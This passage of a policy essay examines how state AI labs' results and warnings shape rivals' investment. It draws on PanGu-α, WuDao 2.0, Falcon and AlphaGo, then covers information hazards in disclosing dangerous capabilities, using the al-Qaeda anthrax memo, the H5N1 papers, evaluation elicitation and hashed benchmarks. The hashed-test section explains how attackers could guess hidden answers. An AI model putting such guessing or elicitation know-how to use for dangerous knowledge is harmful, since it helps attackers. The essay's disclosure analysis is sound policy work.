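Investors react fastest. Their alarm about DeepSeek in January 2025 took about $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*. The Pentagon, by contrast, starts planning a year's budget about two years ahead. Governments can skip procedures when they are frightened, as Stalin's government did within two weeks of Hiroshima, but few AI results will frighten them as much.

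### What officials could add

Critics could dismiss Anthropic's warning about Mythos as advertising. That criticism wouldn't apply to a state lab with no product to sell, though the lab would still have a budget to defend and staff to recruit. When the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced WuDao 2.0 in 2021, Du (2021) wrote in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* that big numbers attract attention and so help labs, including both BAAI and OpenAI, with hiring and business development.

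State labs can also draw on expertise that companies can't hire. Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires classified information, so since 2024 Anthropic has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, to test its models for such knowledge. A government lab could run those tests throughout training. Rival governments would take its findings seriously, but they couldn't check them because the test questions would be secret too.

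An official announcement also implies that the government thinks the capability matters. China's national AI plan of July 2017 gives a rough idea of how much influence that judgement can have. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, called the plan another signal validating the flow of elite money into technology. About six months after the plan, as many as 19 Chinese cities and provinces were working on AI policies, according to The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018). Beijing planned an AI business park costing 13.8 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion), and Hangzhou set up a fund of 10 billion yuan.

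The plan demonstrated no new capability, so the endorsement alone had considerable influence. But Chinese local officials owe their careers to the central government and have strong reason to follow its priorities. Such an endorsement would influence a foreign company far less, and a foreign ministry might see it only as a threat.

### PanGu-α: a large model with one score

State-backed labs have announced large models before, and those announcements show several reasons a result can draw little response. Companies may have already matched or surpassed it, and outsiders may distrust it or never get to see the model.

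PanGu-α, announced in April 2021, was at most half a state project. It was developed jointly by Huawei, Peking University, the startup Recurrent AI and Peng Cheng Lab, which a provincial government sponsors. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) wrote in *PanGu-α* that GPT-3 had inspired the design. They wanted a Chinese equivalent because OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English. They claimed "superior capabilities" and believed PanGu-α was the largest Chinese language model yet.

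Zeng and colleagues reported a single score for the largest version of PanGu-α, which has 200 billion parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of how unsure a model is of the next word, was 15.6, which is about the uncertainty of choosing between 16 equally likely options. Versions with 13 billion and 2.6 billion parameters scored 17.7 and 19.3, so size helped. But the researchers ran the practical tests, such as reading comprehension, only on these smaller versions. When given a few examples to learn from, the 2.6-billion version beat an earlier Chinese model of the same size on 14 of 16 tasks. None of these tests compared PanGu-α with GPT-3.

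The project also ran short of computing power. Zeng and colleagues started with 2,048 Huawei chips and moved half of them to other experiments partway through. They admitted the model was still improving when they stopped training it. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) estimates that the training used about a fifth as much computing as GPT-3's.

Inspur, a Chinese server maker, published a 245-billion-parameter model called Yuan 1.0 that October. It used about five times as much training compute as PanGu-α, and its developers claimed to have surpassed PanGu-α. They were probably trying to catch up with OpenAI, since they explicitly compared their computing budget with GPT-3's. Yuan 1.0 still looks like a reaction to PanGu-α, but Chinese developers did use earlier Chinese models as benchmarks, and Inspur was probably using Huawei's model the same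 way.

### WuDao 2.0: a famous number

BAAI announced WuDao 2.0 on 1 June 2021 and called it the largest model ever, with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as GPT-3 and 150 billion more than Google's Switch Transformer. BAAI said that parts of WuDao beat OpenAI and Google systems at matching images to text, and that its image generator, CogView, beat OpenAI's DALL-E. It claimed nine international records at its conference.

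Journalists reacted to WuDao 2.0 as BAAI had wanted. In the South China Morning Post, Feng described it as the world's most sophisticated language model, ahead of Google's and OpenAI's. *China Says WuDao 2.0 AI Is an Even Better Conversationalist*, in Tom's Hardware, argued that a model with more parameters was likely to be better. But WuDao 2.0 had a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the model's parameters on any one input, so its total size is a poor guide to its ability.

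Ding and Xiao later concluded that the press had overhyped WuDao 2.0. It was a family of separate models, but the coverage had implied a single system that could do everything from writing poems to predicting protein shapes. BAAI never published a paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders couldn't assess it. Its language scores may also not have been comparable with GPT-3's, because the testers might have worded their questions differently.

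No public record shows a Western laboratory starting or enlarging a project because of WuDao 2.0. DeepMind, for instance, had already trained Gopher. BAAI was reacting to OpenAI. It called itself "the OpenAI of China", and Du wrote that its leaders couldn't speak for five minutes at the conference without mentioning OpenAI.

WuDao mattered later through its people and methods. Jie Tang, Z.ai's founder, led its development, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, and Z.ai's GLM models still carry the name of one of the first WuDao models. Yang Zhilin, a founder of PanGu-α partner Recurrent AI, later founded Moonshot AI. Even if its announcements change nobody's mind, a state-backed project can strengthen a country's companies by training their future founders.

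Few outsiders could have tested these models. Ding and Xiao studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and found that only four were open to the public in January 2023, two of them only after fairly strict screening. BAAI's reputation had also suffered by then, because readers had found more than ten plagiarised sections in a 200-page review it published in 2022. That would have given rivals a reason to doubt the lab's next breakthrough.

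### Falcon: a result anyone could check

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government in the United Arab Emirates, avoided the problem of access by publishing its models' weights. In May 2023 it released Falcon-40B, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on Amazon's computers in about two months. The institute claimed that the model beat GPT-3 with 75% of the training computation. Falcon-40B soon led a public ranking run by Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models.

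The ranking turned out to be unreliable. On one of its tests, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Hugging Face gave Falcon-40B about 53% and Meta's LLaMA-65B about 49%, although Meta had published a score of about 63% for LLaMA. Researchers who reran the test got a score close to Meta's, and Hugging Face traced the difference to the way its software marked the answers. With the test's original marking, LLaMA scored about 64% and Falcon about 56%. The institute had done nothing wrong, but Falcon's lead was partly due to Hugging Face's marking. Anyone could discover this because both models were available, which was never true of WuDao 2.0.

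Falcon-180B followed in September 2023, with much more training. It scored 68.7 on the Hugging Face ranking, narrowly ahead of Meta's Llama 2, which had been released two months earlier and scored 67.4. Hugging Face judged Falcon-180B to be somewhere between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4, which had by then been on sale for six months.

The most visible response came from Abu Dhabi itself. In November 2023 its government launched AI71, a company to sell products based on Falcon, and early in 2024 the institute committed $300 million to a foundation to support open models. Developers elsewhere downloaded and adapted Falcon, as they did Meta's models. Falcon may have encouraged other small, rich states to train their own models, but by mid-2023 ChatGPT had already given them enough reason to do so, and nobody has separated Falcon's influence from ChatGPT's.

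### Did AlphaGo cause China's AI plan?

A demonstration can also prompt a government to act without showing that the public wants the technology. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016, about a decade earlier than experts had expected a machine to master the game. Sixteen months later China published its plan to become the world's leading centre for AI by 2030. Many people have called the match China's Sputnik moment. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations makes a strong version of this claim, that the match, like Sputnik, showed a country both that a technology was critical and that it was behind.

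The best direct evidence comes from two professors who advised the Chinese government. They told the New York Times in 2017 that Lee's defeat had profoundly affected Chinese politicians, according to a version of the report in AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*. Quartz noted that the Times did not name them. CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017) adds that they had helped shape the plan. They were well placed to know why politicians supported the plan, but they also had an interest in making it look urgent.

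Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, says the Sputnik moment was a different match, AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese player Ke Jie in May 2017. That match can't explain much of the plan, because the drafters had finished by 8 July, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The timing also casts doubt on the 2016 match as an explanation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Robin Li of Baidu proposes a state-funded "China Brain" programme |
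| 2015 | The government's "Internet Plus" policy includes AI as its 11th item |
| 21 December 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering approves a study of strategy for "AI 2.0" |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| By July 2016 | The central authorities approve the drafting of a national AI plan |
| August 2016 | A list of 15 national science megaprojects has no separate entry for AI |
| Mid to late 2016 | The Obama administration publishes American AI plans and strategies |
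| May 2017 | China adds AI 2.0 as a 16th megaproject |
| July 2017 | China publishes the plan |

The academy's study began 11 weeks before the match and a month before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's first win over a professional, the European champion Fan Hui. The Diplomat reports that the new plan built on this study, which the engineer Pan Yunhe led. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), Pan mentioned AlphaGo as only one of several developments raising expectations. AI's inclusion in Internet Plus, which Geopolitechs notes, also predates AlphaGo. If the match shocked China's leaders as much as the strong version holds, it is odd that AI got no megaproject of its own five months later.

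Scholars also disagree about what drives such plans. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, attributes this one to central planning, in which officials identify the country's main problem and then a cascade of smaller ones to solve. His co-authors Paul Triolo and Graham Webster add that the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and saw AI as a way to stay relevant. The analysis all three published with Elsa Kania within two weeks of the plan does not mention AlphaGo. Six months later, Kania wrote in The Diplomat that the match appeared to have "catalyzed in part" the decision to develop the plan. She also credited Li's proposal, the American strategies and the importance of Go in Chinese culture.

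In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities, and found that the state and international capital had come to talk about AI in similar terms. A story about a sudden awakening would have suited both, which may help explain why the Sputnik story spread.

Kania's modest version fits the dates best. Drafting was approved within four months of the match, so AlphaGo may well have given officials who already wanted a plan the argument they needed, much as Sputnik did for supporters of federal education funding. AlphaGo probably raised the plan's rank and brought it forward, but it didn't give China the idea.

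Even this modest effect is some evidence that a state lab's result could matter. AlphaGo had no customers, outsiders couldn't use it, and most of the visible response came from a government. But anyone who knew Go could follow the games and see who had won, and scores on dangerous-capability evaluations are rarely that easy to understand.

The plan in turn set off American fears of losing an AI race to China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and people in the technology and defence industries noticed it at once. They were reacting to a statement of ambition from a government that, by the plan's own account, had not yet produced major original results in AI.

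### Results that discourage others

Governments have also dampened enthusiasm for a technology. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating some 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of only 250 words, but the demonstration helped attract years of American government funding, and Soviet researchers soon began similar work. In 1966 a committee set up at the request of American government agencies reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. Federal funding collapsed and stayed low for more than a decade. The committee was right about the machines of its time, but its report may have delayed the development of better ones.

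A lab's failure is informative only if the lab was good enough to succeed. In the earlier example, a rival thinks a goal is 80% likely to be feasible and needs 60% to keep investing. Suppose a state lab tries for years and reports failure. If the lab had a 90% chance of reaching a feasible goal, the rival lowers its estimate to 29% and gives up. If the lab's chance was only 50%, the rival lowers its estimate to 67% and carries on. Inspur evidently didn't take the disappointing PanGu-α as a sign that large models were a mistake, since everyone could see that Huawei had stopped early.

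Reporting that an approach failed can even lead a rival to invest. Suppose a rival sees two possible routes to a goal and believes there is a 25% chance that the first works, a 25% chance that the second works, and a 50% chance that neither does. It can afford to try only one, at a cost of 30 for a prize worth 100. Its expected return is 25, less than the cost, so it stays out. If a lab then proves that one route fails, the other's chance of working rises to one in three and the expected return to 33, so the rival invests. DeepSeek's report that tree search had not worked well for reasoning models probably saved other teams time in this way.

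Something similar happened to the race to build larger models. In March 2022 DeepMind used its Chinchilla model to show that its rivals had been making models too big and training them on too little text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same amount of computing. Ding and Xiao write that the race for ever larger models abated afterwards. Developers did not spend less on AI, but they had learned how to get better models for the same money.

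### Demonstrations that a safety method works

OpenAI published the best-known success in January 2022, reporting that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Other companies adopted the method, partly because it made models easier to sell. A safety result that also improves the product will therefore spread quickly, and may add to the commercial rush.

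A government body has already helped to produce a result that makes models safer without making them more appealing. In August 2025 researchers from AISI and EleutherAI reported that removing text related to biological weapons from the training data greatly reduced their models' knowledge of the subject. That knowledge remained much lower even after up to 300 million tokens of further training intended to restore it. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing and didn't impair the models' other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it.

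Companies were moving in the same direction, so the study's influence is hard to isolate. OpenAI had filtered similar material from the training data of its open-weight models, released days earlier. But AISI and EleutherAI published their models and showed that filtering takes little compute, which gave developers one less reason not to do it.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that disaster is less likely when teams give up less ability for safety. In the earlier example, a leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy ran a 70% chance of disaster. If a new method halved the ability a team must give up for each unit of safety, the same lead would allow twice the safety level, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%. This calculation extends their model and assumes that the set of competitors stays the same. A government or company that had stayed out for fear of an accident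 might now join, which would offset some of the gain.

### When a state lab's result would change decisions

Suppose a state lab reported that its model could locate submerged missile submarines from satellite data that navies had considered useless for this. No company has shown this or has much reason to try. Several navies could afford to attempt it but presumably doubt that it would work. They could test the claim on their own submarines, whose positions they know, without access to the lab's model. The second navy to succeed would still gain a great deal, because it could learn how exposed its own fleet was.

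Each of these features matters. If a company had already sold such a system, the report would change few beliefs. If the navies had no satellite data or AI researchers, they couldn't act on it. If they couldn't check it, their response would depend heavily on the lab's record. If only the first to succeed gained anything, the news might persuade the others to stop. Like Falcon, a general chatbot that a state lab announced in late 2026 would not be new, however good it was.

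Even the submarine result would not set off a scramble like the one after ChatGPT. A handful of governments would react, mostly in secret and through existing contractors, and the public might learn of it years later. Commercial investors would join in large numbers only if they also saw a market in the result, for example if the lab had found a much cheaper way to train all kinds of models.

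## How can a lab warn about a danger without inviting others to copy it?

If the staff of a state lab find that their model can do something dangerous and decide to disclose it, they can tell everyone or only the people able to repair the weakness, give exact scores or a single sentence, and speak now or in three months. Rivals learn something different in each case. Biologists have argued over the same decisions since at least 2001, and their disputes are the longest record of what follows such disclosures.

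### How true information does harm

The usual name for this problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A blueprint for a hydrogen bomb is a data hazard, because it contains the specifics a builder needs. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, since a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. Proof that something can be built is an idea hazard. Bostrom notes that merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible can make it more likely that somebody else will succeed in building one.

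An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to an idea that is already public. There are so many ways to do harm that finding the best one takes a long search. A defender who publicly ranks the worst vulnerabilities does part of that search for attackers, and a more accurate ranking helps them more. Publishing information can therefore add risk even if it was already on the internet.

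A warning can also reach a rival that had never considered the idea. That rival may then raise its estimate of V, the value of the prize in the investment threshold used earlier, because officials rarely issue urgent warnings about weapons they think useless.

Hiding an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at secrecy may infer that the secret is valuable, as Flerov did when American physics papers stopped appearing. How a warning is presented matters too, because a vivid description can move people when a dry one would not. Bostrom's paper lists these effects but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are.

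### The al-Qaeda memorandum

*Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reproduces a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. It came from two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul in late 2001, which the seller claimed were from Atif's office. Zawahiri had been reading a book on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that his side had overlooked these weapons, despite their danger, until "the enemy drew our attention to them" by voicing concern about how easy they were to make. The next month the two men started a weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

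Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the enemy in question may have been William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 he held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. If so, a prop meant to alarm Americans also made the warning memorable to people who wanted to attack them.

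The memorandum is the best-documented attention hazard, but it doesn't show that the warnings created al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced that interest to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which was a demonstration rather than a warning. Al-Qaeda also had a committee for weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. The group evidently wanted these weapons before American warnings pointed its search towards germs. In the memorandum, Zawahiri was also making the case for a new project to a colleague, and the enemy's fear was a good argument for it.

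The warnings had given al-Qaeda a goal but not the means to reach it, and the programme failed. Its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain and complained that he had too little money, so Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the American-led invasion of October 2001 drove him from his laboratory.

The danger is greater when a government takes a warning as a hint that a weapon is useful. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, mention that the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty in which governments renounced germ warfare, suggested to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful. Japan developed germ weapons and used them in the Second World War.

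### What a safety test gives away

The people who proposed dangerous-capability evaluations for AI knew from the start that warning about a danger could invite others to copy it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged developers to run such tests and listed the harm the tests could do.

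Shevlane and colleagues warn that a published test score might reveal a new offensive technology and so attract money to weapons programmes, hacking units or governments that want to oppress their citizens. Citing Ord on the atomic bomb, they ask developers and auditors to be cautious about sharing such results, but they don't say when to withhold them entirely.

The test questions are a separate risk. Labs use a list of dangerous questions with correct answers to measure what a model knows, but another developer can also train a model on it.

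Testers can also spread a capability by explaining how they brought it out. To learn the most that a model can do, they have to give it better instructions or extra training, and describing a clever method would help anyone who has a similar model. Shevlane and colleagues worry most about techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so many people now have a similar model on which to try these techniques.

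Finally, researchers sometimes train a model to be dangerous so that they can study it. Doing this with a standard recipe reveals little that is new. But Shevlane and colleagues say that if producing the capability would itself merit a research paper, the work is comparable to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new properties, and may need very high security.

A state lab could publish a result while withholding its questions, techniques and deliberately dangerous models. That would remove most of the help with method but not the demonstration effect. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and argue that the hardest missing piece is the most hazardous to publish. For a company that already has the chips, the staff and the published methods, that piece may well be confidence that the attempt will succeed.

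Shevlane and colleagues also worried about competitors who meant no harm. A result shared before release can reveal a coming product, and a rival may then rush out its own and spend less time on safety. Since dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, a developer may also learn from a rival's results that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up, as in the race models described earlier.

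Under the proposed compromise, developers would promptly tell one another about models that behave in ways nobody intended, but would only outline the training unless the training method caused the problem. They would report dangerous capabilities only when a model passed a threshold, set high enough to hide the details, and would share more when they released the model.

The same paper recommends engaging demonstrations, such as videos, to show officials and the public what the models can do. This is in tension with its warning about results, especially after Cohen's bag of sugar. A lab could reduce the tension by showing the video to ministers in a closed room.

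### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment.

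The speech gave away the existence proof before any official had considered whether it should. The argument that followed was about the method.

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only after removing the details others would need to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes this as the first such request in the history of science.

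Board members feared that a malicious person, group or government could use the details to build a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They judged that the likely benefits for vaccines and monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk. The plan was still to give the details to authorised researchers, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

Supporters of full publication replied that the people watching for a natural pandemic needed to know which mutations to look for. The mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though not all in the same one. Other critics thought that he and Kawaoka should never have done the experiments, so for them the debate over publication came too late.

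Nobody set up the system for authorised researchers. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting concluded that such a system could not be set up quickly, and preferred full publication after a delay. The Dutch government meanwhile tried to control Fouchier's paper under its export rules. In March the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed itself, backing full publication of one unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6 (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

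No one is publicly known to have made a weapon from Fouchier's and Kawaoka's H5N1 results. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, since few groups have both the skill and the wish to do so. Scientists did continue related work, including a team in Harbin, China, that reported a comparable result in guinea pigs in 2013. But virologists worried about H5N1 might have done such work without Fouchier's example. He and Kawaoka succeeded at nearly the same time, which suggests that the idea was within reach of several laboratories.

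The dispute changed the rules for later research more than it changed the two papers. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues paused this kind of work in January 2012 for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The controversy revealed that the United States had no general policy on research that could create a pandemic virus. By February 2013 the health department had a policy for H5N1 that required projects to meet seven conditions before receiving funding.

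Epstein thinks the most important condition was that the virus could also arise in nature. If it couldn't, it would threaten people only through an accident or theft in the research programme itself. He criticises the 2024 American policy for dropping this condition.

A state AI lab could adopt a similar rule and refuse to develop a dangerous ability that ordinary progress would be unlikely to produce. The rule would allow it to develop hacking skill of the kind Claude Mythos showed, since other companies' models were gaining it anyway. The lab would have to decide before the experiment, while there is no result to suppress.

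### Six ways to release a result

| Option | What rivals learn | What defenders learn | What the public learns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | That it works, how well and often how | Everything, at the same moment as attackers | Everything, and experts can check it | Attackers act before defenders are ready |
| Reporting that a threshold was passed | That it works | That they should prepare, but not where to begin | That the lab sees a danger | Rivals still get the existence proof, and doubters ignore the warning |
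| Delay | Nothing at first, unless word gets out | Nothing at first | Nothing at first | Someone else succeeds while defenders wait |
| Briefing defenders or allied governments | Little, until somebody talks | A great deal if briefed, nothing otherwise | Little | Leaks, and resentment among those left out |
| Classification | Possibly a clue from the silence | Only what officials choose to pass on | Nothing | Spies get in, and outsiders can't correct mistakes |
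| Hashed test set | The questions, and any score the lab releases | A way to test their own models | A score it must take on trust | Attackers guess answers, and developers misreport scores |

Full publication is easiest to defend when anyone capable of misusing a result would soon find it anyway. Lewis and colleagues argue that openness does little harm if the likely attackers are few and skilled, but that publicising even an easy discovery is risky if they are many and unskilled. AI fits both cases, because only a skilled organisation can train a rival model, but if it releases the weights, everyone else can use them.

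When researchers working on mouse control found that a mousepox virus they had altered killed vaccinated mice, the Australian government chose in 2001 to make the result public. The fear was that somebody would alter smallpox in the same way. Officials thought publishing was safer, partly because another team might otherwise make the same discovery by accident. Critics saw only danger in publishing, while some experts credited the paper with prompting work on drugs to back up the smallpox vaccine.

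Reporting only that a model has passed a threshold hides how far ahead the lab is, which may calm a race between companies, but it does much less to reduce the demonstration effect. In the earlier example, a credible report raised a doubter's p from 0.2 to 0.83, and a bare announcement from an equally trusted lab would do the same. Exact scores would mainly help the rival estimate its costs. The level of the threshold matters more. Rivals learn little from the announcement if their own models have already passed the threshold, but if no other lab has reached it, the announcement shows them that a specific capability is possible. If a lab promises to report every crossing, rivals can also take its silence as a sign that it has not passed the threshold yet.

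Delay and private briefings work best together, and security researchers have long combined them. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company that made the software, waits (often 90 days) and then publishes. But a model's general skill at finding flaws threatens everyone who runs software, so no one company can fix it the way it can repair a single flaw.

Suppose defenders need three months to protect themselves once they hear of a new capability. Rivals would reach it in ten months without any news, or within seven months of an announcement if that comes sooner. If the lab publishes at once, every defender is ready four months before rivals arrive. If it briefs selected defenders now and publishes three months later, those defenders are ready seven months ahead, and everyone else is still ready four months ahead. The delay therefore helps some defenders without hurting the others, unless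 a rival is secretly ahead. If that rival will reach the capability in month five whatever the lab does, immediate publication would protect everyone with two months to spare. Under the delay, defenders outside the briefing would be ready only in month six, a month too late.

The choice therefore depends on whom the lab can brief and how sure it is of its lead. Anthropic briefed about 50 organisations on Mythos, and the exclusion of others drew complaints from China. Allied governments could pass the warning to many more defenders, but each added recipient increases the risk of a leak.

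Classification appeals to governments that might want to use the capability themselves. In their 2020 article *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examined how states choose between keeping military abilities secret and revealing them. Revealing an ability may deter an adversary, but the adversary may also find a way to defeat it. Green and Long argue that revealing makes more sense when the state has other ways of doing the same job and when the adversary can do little in response.

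Hacking skill usually fails the second test, because the adversary can patch its software. A military would see those patches as a loss, while a safety agency would want everyone to make them, so whether the world is warned could depend on which part of government runs the state lab.

Secrecy is also temporary. Bostrom suggests that if a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing the next generation sooner may not lengthen its lead and may just hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons. A classified lab far ahead of its rivals could have the same effect without announcing anything.

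### Hiding the answers

A lab can publish a test of dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers by releasing only hashes of them. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) applied the idea to exams for AI models.

Experts write questions and hash the answers. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers. The auditor keeps only the questions on which enough hashes agree and publishes them with the hashed answers. Developers can hash a model's answer and see whether it matches, but the published file doesn't contain the right answer. Even a small difference in wording produces a different hash, so each question must have a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

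An attacker can still guess the answer. Bricman slows guessing by choosing a hash that takes about a minute to compute on one processor core. Trying 10,000 possible answers would then take one core about a week, or 100 cores less than two hours. But an attacker can use an AI model to list the most likely answers first. If the right one is among the first 100, a single core can find it in under two hours.

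The method also can't prevent a developer from lying about a score. The questions stay readable, so they reveal which topics the experts consider dangerous. Bricman cites the al-Qaeda memorandum and proposes mixing the sensitive questions with harmless ones. That weakens the test, because if only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% and get all of those wrong.

Hashing protects the test questions but doesn't reduce the demonstration effect of a high score, so a state lab that used it would still have to decide what to say about the results.

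### The case for telling people more

Defenders can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of, and a warning without evidence may not persuade them to spend money. Anthropic's critics called its Mythos warning marketing, and AISI's tests gave British ministers firmer evidence to quote.

Withholding evidence can also prolong a false alarm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal let them withhold the genetic sequence because there was no treatment. According to Lewis and colleagues, this limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the toxin's sequence and its resistance to antitoxins. The researchers had acted responsibly, but their caution delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than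 they thought.

If a state lab's evaluation were faulty and it announced only that its model had passed a threshold, nobody outside could find the fault, and rivals might start programmes to match an ability that did not exist, as the United States did during the missile gap. The lab would be withholding information that clarifies how serious a hazard is, which Lewis and colleagues argue has great value.

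Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary from August 2026, applies a similar argument to government testers. These testers are meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims. If nobody knows who they are or what standard they use, people may suspect favouritism when a model passes and politics when one fails. The commentary accepts that officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but says they should not hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it.

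This argument supports publishing rules more strongly than publishing results. A government can publish its criteria, its testers' qualifications and its appeals procedure without revealing any new model capability. Results need to be judged separately. Lewis and colleagues propose disclosing them in whatever way most favours defenders over attackers, for example by checking who wants access or by not publicising a misuse that specialists could work out for themselves. OpenAI's forecasters also expected quieter publicity to slow imitation, though the effect was probably small for a product that anyone could try.

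A lab can reduce the conflict between secrecy and proof by publishing the hash of a document that describes its finding. Months later, once defenders have finished, it can release the document, and anyone can check that the text is unchanged. This would prove that the lab had the evidence when it gave the warning, but it would not help a sceptical hospital manager who has to decide this week whether to act on it.

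### What testers and companies disclose now

Britain's AISI now publishes more than the other government tester. Its reports on Mythos and GPT-5.5 gave success rates, budgets and the weaknesses of the simulated networks. These details give defenders a fair idea of the danger, but the Mythos case showed that competitors can learn from the comparisons too.

CAISI, the American centre, was already reticent in May 2026, when it said that it had carried out about 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but did not name the models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* (2026). In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out President Trump's new order on testing, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan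 Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They said the centre went on testing models internally. Some of them saw the instruction as a struggle over who would control testing, and they did not mention fear of imitation as a reason for it.

The halt was incomplete, because the centre's findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Chinese models released after the instruction, still became public. Publishing these findings carries less risk of a demonstration effect, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it. It also suits a government that wants to measure its main competitor.

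The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts the halt in publication with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, share the data with the public and set national standards. The comparison is fair on accountability, but published findings about dangerous AI capabilities could help a hostile government build weapons, while crash-test data does not.

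A White House official confirmed in August that the voluntary testing framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether they had taken part. Sam Altman chose to say publicly that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive".

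The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. The two had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This kind of secrecy covers the rules as well as the results, though only the results could lead others to imitate the work.

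In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it built with the American centre, whose 600 questions have both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale published overall results for about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, while the best answered about 67%. It kept the test data private, mainly so that no model could train on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale also reported that models usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Policymakers can act on that finding, and an attacker would learn little from it that they couldn't quickly discover by using a chatbot.

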